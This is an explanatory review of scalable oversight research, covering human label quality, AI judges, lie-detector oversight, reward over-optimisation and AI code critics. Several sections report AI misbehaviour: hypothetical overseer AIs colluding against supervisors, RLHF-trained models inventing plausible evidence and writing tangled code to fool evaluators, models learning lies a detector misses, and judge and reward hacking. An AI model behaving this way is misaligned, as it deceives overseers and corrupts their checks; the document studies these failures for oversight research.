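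In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns their ratings perfectly also learns the errors. He doesn't expect people to be able to check a powerful system's plans by inspecting them, because the consequences depend on parts of the world that people don't understand well enough. He also doubts that a second AI would solve this, because sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against their supervisors. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. This works only if the checker can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks a human-level intelligence couldn't do. The argument therefore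 applies much more to superintelligent overseers than to today's AI judges.

Debate, which Irving helped invent, discourages collusion between two models by giving them opposite rewards. A debater that lets a false claim pass loses points to its opponent. It is an open question whether models trained this way would still compete when they could gain more outside the debate.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he also thinks the problem is hard. He told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was "already". He describes the companies' strategy as a mixture of training models to have a good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring, and he thinks it could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what researchers can learn in advance. For instance, they could describe a superintelligent model mathematically as a collection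 of reasoning shortcuts that people lack, and try to prove that an oversight method gives the right answer in that setting. They could also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to matter later. Both approaches might show which methods get past the obstacle before anyone builds a superintelligence. Irving says nobody can yet prove that any of the methods in use would work at scale.

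Yudkowsky expects many of the decisive problems not to appear in systems weak enough to study safely. If he is right, success with those systems would be little evidence of what happens later. Irving thinks at least some of the problems can be written down and solved beforehand. The problem of obfuscated arguments is some evidence for Irving's view, because researchers found it in experiments with human debaters, long before any model was superhuman. But they have not found a good solution to it, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

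### Impossible, or only unproven

None of these objections proves that automated oversight cannot work. A proof would have to cover every way of training and examining a model, including ways nobody has invented yet. The vault example, for instance, shows that human answers alone can't single out an honest reporter, but developers might have other evidence, such as the model's internal workings.

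Even the most pessimistic authors usually make their predictions conditional. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. This leaves open the possibility that better methods could prevent extinction, though Yudkowsky doubts that today's institutions would find them in time.

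Senior people at AI companies say the methods are unproven. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes a post that Hubinger wrote in September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a warning about superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so, although he believed the company was doing its best. In the same month, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. These are expert judgments, not measurements, but both men know their companies' unpublished work, and neither statement helps their companies commercially.

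How much a developer should worry about an unproven method depends on what happens when it fails. An AI reviewer that misses some bugs is still useful if someone can fix them later. Developers need much stronger evidence before using the same reviewer to decide whether a superintelligent system is safe to release. Waiting for that evidence also carries risks. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems. He still hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share minimum safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

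## How good are human labels, and how much does their quality matter?

Whether automated labels are an improvement depends on how good the human ones are. Developers often measure the quality of human labels by how often labellers agree, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. If every comparison had one right choice and all mistakes were random and independent, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. But labellers may have shared some mistakes, and people can disagree about matters of taste without anyone being wrong.

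Tasks with known answers are more informative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged whether computer programs were correct. Two people's judgments correlated at 0.63 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but people's judgments correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. If people had made their mistakes independently, only correctness would have linked their judgments, and two people's judgments would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual figure of 0.63 suggests that they shared many mistakes.

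Some shared mistakes come from judging an answer by its style. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also cite a case in which a model exploited a reward model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by writing longer but lower-quality answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a share p of people would prefer answer A to answer B after careful thought, and labellers accidentally flip their choice with probability e. The share who choose A is then

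p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 0.5, though its lead in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.75 points. The main effect of the noise is that the developer needs more labels. Putting A's share two standard errors above an even split takes about 7 labels if nobody flips a choice, and about 27 if people flip a fifth of their choices. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the true preference by solving for p: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

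Neither remedy works if labellers systematically prefer confidently stated falsehoods, since extra labels only make the developer more certain that those falsehoods are correct. A strong model trained on such labels can learn the error thoroughly. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that the strong model can become confidently wrong where its weaker teacher has blind spots.

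To correct a systematic error, a developer has to know its direction in each case, which requires either ground truth or a good account of what the labellers believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* takes the second approach and proposes a relaxed version that needs a less precise model of those beliefs. It also finds that some ambiguity about people's values can remain.

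### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading people. One task used QuALITY, the questions about long stories and articles that Bowman and colleagues also used, cut down to two answer choices. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote, and they could run it and write their own tests. The correct QuALITY answers came from people who had worked without a time limit, and each program was checked against an average of 34 tests.

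The researchers trained one reading model against a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

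RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three setups, but people approved the models' answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer (the false-positive rate) and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
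| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The researchers calculated the false-positive rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first setup, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

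The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

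The reading models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence they invented before it was sometimes nonsensical. Afterwards, they supported wrong answers with plausible statistics and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. After RLHF, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

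The models had only about 7 billion parameters, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward was built to resemble a hurried reviewer. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of what would happen when developers give experts hours to check an answer. But the Chatbot Arena reward, which was based on real users' preferences, increased accepted errors about as much as the reward designed for the task.

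### More research, but no more accuracy

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined longer checking. It gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each of two possible answers, then saw GPT-4's answer and learned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without other AI systems. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

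GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who had GPT-4's suggestions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, and on average did no better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants said they sided with the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

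Some of that increase could be reasonable. Someone who is 75% sure of an answer, and who would find the error in a fifth of wrong answers, should become 79% sure if they find nothing, even when they have missed an error. Participants also moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. However much of the increase was bias rather than sensible inference, participants found too few errors for their research to be worth the time.

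The suggestions may have failed because most weren't useful. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that on average only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each discussed four such questions with a GPT-3.5 model. The model alone scored 75%, and people who could question it freely scored 69%. People who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. These people did better than the free-questioning group when the model was wrong, but they also moved less towards its answers in general, which may be why their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

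The result seems to conflict with Bowman and colleagues' finding that people using a model did better than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on the exam questions in MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That raises accuracy without anyone catching the model in an error, and it helps less as models learn what people know. The evidence is indirect, because people may send more messages about harder questions. The reanalysis found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants did not have time to read the whole story and so had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

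These experiments tested only simple kinds of help, with lay people and two-choice questions. Recchia and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions about scalable oversight from their null results. The models date from 2023, and a newer model would be right more often, so it would be even harder to do better than simply accepting its answers.

### Asking experts what they can rule out

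A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge. Each answer option belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask only whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

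Suppose there are K options and the model's accuracy is A. The model is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions. Since the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, the model will have chosen it in one out of every K − 1 of its errors. This gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions on which the model chose the excluded option)

If each question has four options and a model chooses the excluded one 10% of the time, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. This calculation gives overall accuracy but doesn't show which of the remaining answers are right.

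Exclusions contain less information than answers, so an equally precise estimate needs more of them. It takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. A model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions needs 3.9 exclusions for every ordinary label, and one that is 20% accurate on sixteen-option questions needs 71.

The small model GPT-5 nano scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when graded against the full answer key. Estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 77.0%, but they varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Adding a larger set of exclusions to 300 ordinary labels reduced the estimated error from 2.4 to 1.8 points. The method did badly when a model had to sort 496 Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries. Exclusions alone put the model's accuracy at 10.8%, while ordinary labels put it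 at 19.4%.

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining several calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. However, they generated all the "expert" replies from answer keys, so the experiments test the statistics but not whether real specialists can rule out options reliably.

The formula also depends on choosing the excluded option uniformly at random from the wrong ones. If experts could pick which option to exclude, they would probably name the most absurd one, which the model would rarely choose. With four options, a model with 70% accuracy might then choose the excluded option only 2% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 94%. Picking the expert at random prevents this, provided that the experts' fields don't overlap and their answers are right. Errors in the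 measured share have a larger effect when there are more options. A one-point error shifts the accuracy estimate by three points with four options and by fifteen with sixteen.

### Using a lie detector to direct expert review

Expert review is also more efficient if experts see only the answers most likely to be dishonest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Trusted labellers first mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. It then scores every answer in the preference data. Expensive, trusted labellers judge the answers it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest. A reward model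 learns from the resulting comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller. The cheap labeller preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, so the model's best strategy was to tell lies that the detector would miss. Some training runs produced a model that did this, with deception rates above 85%, while others produced an honest one. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a training method that explored fewer new answers.

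Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The share could have risen instead, because a larger model might be better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses.

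Still, 14% is a lot for a detector that catches 99% of lies, since it would miss only 1% even if the model lied in every answer. Training seems to have pushed the model towards the kinds of lies the detector misses. Part of the 14% may also be measurement error, because GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time in Cundy and Gleave's check.

The method becomes impractical when the detector's training data differs from the data it screens. Hollinsworth and colleagues set detectors to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen, another family of models. Detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. For 100,000 honest answers from Qwen, these detectors would trigger at least 43,000 unnecessary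 expert reviews, compared with 1,900 for the detector trained on matching data. When set to catch a high share of lies, a detector trained on text from other models also flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, drops the expert review during training and gives every flagged answer a negative reward. It worked about as well as the full method, but only because the detector flagged few honest answers in that test.

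The lies in these experiments were also easy to define. Each contradicted facts in the model's instructions, so a monitor could have spotted it just by reading the text. Wen and colleagues tested a similar type of detector. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own models, which RLHF had made misleading. A lie detector needs some internal sign that an answer is false, and a model that has only learned which arguments people accept may not have one.

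### Asking people what they want

People know more about what they want than about whether a program is correct. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) use this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* to help non-experts specify a website before a model builds it. Their system divides a request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, into a tree of small decisions about functions, business rules and design. It asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". After each group of questions, it records the user's preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the model that will write the code.

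To test the system, the researchers wrote detailed requirements for 37 cases based on real websites and measured how many of those requirements appeared in the final document.

| Model writing the document | No dialogue | Ordinary dialogue | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

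Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, which is the relative gain over ordinary dialogue with Gemini. But ordinary dialogue with Gemini did worse than no dialogue at all. The gain over no dialogue was 19% with Gemini and only about 4% with Claude.

A language model with the full requirements played almost all the "users", and another language model scored the results. Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases. Scores also rose with the number of questions in those cases, but one person is too few to show how well the system works for people whose wishes are vague or change along the way.

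The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions, using only user feedback as the reward: fewer "don't care" replies earned a higher reward. This raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, which is weak support for their claim that non-expert feedback alone can guide a stronger model. Adding a reward based on the full requirements raised the average to 55.9%.

This method deals with misunderstandings at the start of a project, but someone still has to check whether the finished code does what the document asks.

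### More labels, better labels or different questions

Whether to buy more labels or better ones depends partly on the budget. Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of people would prefer an answer after careful thought. Cheap labels bias the estimate by 10 points, while expert labels are unbiased but cost fifty times as much. The money for 500 cheap labels would buy only ten expert labels, and an estimate from those ten would typically be off by about 16 points through chance alone, so the cheap labels are better. With ten times the budget, the expert labels are better, because an estimate from 100 of them would typically be off by about 5 points, while one from 5,000 cheap labels would still be off by 10.

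Label quality therefore matters more as datasets grow. Developers can look for shared biases by having trusted experts check a small sample. Labellers may agree with each other much more often than chance and the experts' verdicts can explain, as the evaluators in the programming study did. In that case, collecting more labels of the same kind won't fix the shared bias.

Developers can get better labels only if someone can judge the answer when given enough time. Otherwise they have to ask about something people do know, such as which options lie outside their field or what they want a website to do. Smaller questions aren't always easier, though. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's research suggestions broke a hard question into parts, but many parts would have taken a non-expert a long time to research.

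## Can AI judges take the place of human labellers?

A language model can compare two answers far more cheaply than a person can. But its labels can replace human ones only if a model trained on them is at least as good as one trained on human labels, and if the labels stay reliable as training pushes that model towards whatever the judge rewards.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF to help even with harmful requests, and wrote 16 principles in plain English. One is an instruction to identify ways in which an answer is harmful, unethical, toxic or illegal.

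In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. For example, when a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommends an app. The researchers then have it criticise that answer under a randomly chosen principle, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. It then rewrites the answer to advise against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then trained a fresh model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

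In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model picks the less harmful one using a principle from another set of 16. The label is a probability, so a close comparison might be recorded as 60 to 40. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

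People still wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the models what to do, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also supplied every helpfulness label and judged the finished models, but they no longer decided which of two answers was less harmful. Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them before real use.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because workers graded the model trained on human labels by a standard it had not been trained to meet. Those labels came from an earlier project whose workers had picked the more harmless answer, which was often a refusal to discuss the subject. For the new comparison, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's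 objection. Some of the improvement probably came from better instructions rather than from the AI judge. Still, changing the instructions is much easier with an AI judge, because developers can rewrite a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone.

The written critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revised answer was better, so reading them is not a reliable way to find out why an answer changed. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique.

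Training for too long also produced judge hacking, in which the assistant became overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Letting the feedback model reason before choosing made its labels more accurate but also pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant's answers became more extreme. The researchers got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

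### From principles to rules and rubrics

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the judgment to the model. Rubrics, the lists of criteria written for each prompt, divide it into narrower questions. Rule-based rewards do the same for a whole class of prompts, such as requests the model should refuse. In both cases, the reward can be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (criterion 1 met) + w₂ × (criterion 2 met) + …

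For a medical question, a doctor might give five points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, three for the right dose and one for clear language. A polished answer with the wrong dose would lose three points, whereas a judge comparing whole answers might overlook the error. Developers can also check the judge on each criterion separately to see where it disagrees with doctors.

But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If no criterion mentions invented citations, an answer can contain several and still get full marks. Training also teaches the model to exploit the criterion that is easiest to fake, so if the judge accepts any mention of urgent care, the model will soon mention it in every answer.

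### Comparing AI labels with human labels

The most direct comparison is still Lee, Phatale and colleagues' *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model on either human preferences or the preferences of the largest PaLM 2. Human graders then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The rows marked "adjusted" estimate what the graders would have preferred if the answers had been equally long.

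| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries, adjusted | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful answers, adjusted | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences between human and AI labels were not statistically significant for summaries and helpfulness, but AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

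The large PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset, but they tested the model only on comparisons in which the human labeller was very confident. Those are easier, so the figures don't show that the model was as good as another person. Its agreement with people was lower in dialogue, at best 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

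Reward models trained on AI labels were also worse at predicting human preferences. On summaries, they matched the human choice 74% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on human labels, yet the final models were equally good. Even the smallest PaLM 2, which agreed with people only 63% of the time, gave labels good enough to train a model whose summaries graders preferred to the starting model's in 68% of cases. This may be because many of its errors were close to random and cancelled out over a large dataset. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to how useful an AI judge will be for training.

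Combining the two kinds of label did not help in this study. However, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes how researchers developed a hybrid of human and AI feedback because RLAIF had made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. This difference between harmlessness and correctness is plausible because a model can learn from ordinary text what most people find offensive, but recognising an incorrect answer requires knowledge of the subject.

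In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people could judge the summaries and conversations by reading them. The results are good evidence that AI labels can save money where human labels already work. They provide little evidence about tasks on which people would choose the wrong answer, because the human graders comparing the finished models would make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the gold standard in areas such as medicine and law.

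### Biases that more judges don't remove

AI judges sometimes choose an answer because of its position rather than its content. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, usually the first, and the smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the two verdicts largely solves this problem, because a judge that always picks the second answer then rates both equally, although its rating provides no information about which is better.

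Length is harder to correct for because longer answers are sometimes better. Both AI judges and people tend to favour wordy answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, both trained models wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the starting model's, and adjusting for length lowered both success rates by 12 percentage points.

Judges also favour their own answers. Using a different model as the judge looks like an easy solution, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that it isn't enough, because judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. To measure this, they introduced CAPA, written κ, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

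κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions, and they pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice.

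Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had a key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

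Shared mistakes also limit what a second judge can add. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the errors in a set of flawed answers. If their misses are independent, both overlook only 4% of the errors. If they miss the same ones, both overlook 20%, and the second judge contributes nothing. For two equally accurate judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, the share that both miss is

m² + κ × m(1 − m)

where m is the share each judge misses and κ is measured on the flawed answers. With m = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, this comes to 12%, three times what a developer would expect from independent judges. Adding more judges and taking a majority vote runs into the same problem.

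Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. These results are correlations on multiple-choice questions from models that are now old, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating κ for today's judges. A developer who wants to use several judges can directly measure how often they make the same mistakes by planting known errors and counting how many all the judges miss.

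### Why the reward keeps rising while quality falls

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail as a training signal, because training pushes a model towards answers the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to define the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies.

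They measured how far training had moved the language model with the KL divergence, the average of log(π / π₀) over the trained model's answers. This is the average of the penalty term in the RLHF formula, without its weight β. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

true reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the starting model has a true reward of 0. The a term stands for the gain and the b term for the damage from over-optimisation. The reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero when d is e times larger, or about 2.7 times. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, it changes like this:

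| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The imperfect reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell that the model being trained is getting worse.

Random errors explain part of the gap. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, the highest scores are due partly to quality and partly to luck. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better than average. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind makes progress slower than it looks but cannot make quality fall.

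Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this simple noise, such as errors that grow as the model's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. If those training answers had between 100 and 300 words and the longer ones were usually better, the reward model may score 2,000 words of padding even higher.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the trade-off, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

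*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines later methods that try to do without a reward model by training the language model directly on preference pairs. The same formula fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Another option is to have the judge score answers during training, instead of a reward model. A general-purpose judge doesn't depend on the starting model's answers, which a reward model learns from and which make it outdated as the model changes. When Lee and colleagues tried this, graders preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary RLAIF with the same judge, or 56% after adjusting for length. However, the model can learn to exploit the judge, and the RLAIF baseline collapsed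 in a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment on debate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits what training can gain. In their simplified model, no method can exceed

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies. The developer could gain by training further if K is below the logarithm, but once K is above it, further training can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

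The logarithm limits the main advantage of AI labels, which is that developers can buy more of them. If pM is 1,000, the gain is at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit to about 4.5σ, only 14% more. The law also assumes that labels differ from the true reward only by random noise. It therefore doesn't cover an AI judge's systematic biases, which more labels would not correct.

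### Keeping a person and giving them a critic

A developer who doesn't trust an AI judge to decide can still use it to point out problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on errors in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of that code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could much more easily tell useful critiques from ones that merely sounded good. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

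CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless".

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone. They found about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments, and they deleted comments more often than they added new ones.

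This is a better result for teamwork than Recchia and colleagues found in contract law and surgery, where people who researched GPT-4's answers were no more accurate than the model. The task probably matters more than the model here. A programmer can test a claim about one line of code by running it, but a layperson has no similarly quick way to test a claim about surgery.

OpenAI has since put automated review into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewer trained as part of OpenAI's coding model Codex checks every pull request (proposed code change) inside the company. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the change.

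The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that engineers would keep reading its comments. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. In training, false alarms matter less because they don't take up anyone's time, so the team recommends a separate, more sensitive checker there.

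Code authors made changes in response to 53% of the Codex reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer is still effective on code from its own model. But the rates cover only problems the reviewer noticed. When Codex both writes and reviews the code, the greatest danger is a bug it misses both times, which produces no comment. The team's tests on known bugs have the same gap, since they include only problems that people had confirmed. The team also observed that fewer approved changes needed bug fixes later, which is more relevant evidence, but it gives no figures.

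People may also soon be unable to correct the reviewer. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. Few engineers can spend an hour on every comment, and Trębacz reports that some of her colleagues have started to rely on the reviewer to verify their code.

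## Can a strong model learn more than its weak labels contain?

People who can no longer correct a model's work may still be able to give labels good enough to train it. If the model already knows how to do the task, the labels only have to indicate which task the developer wants. This hope depends on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

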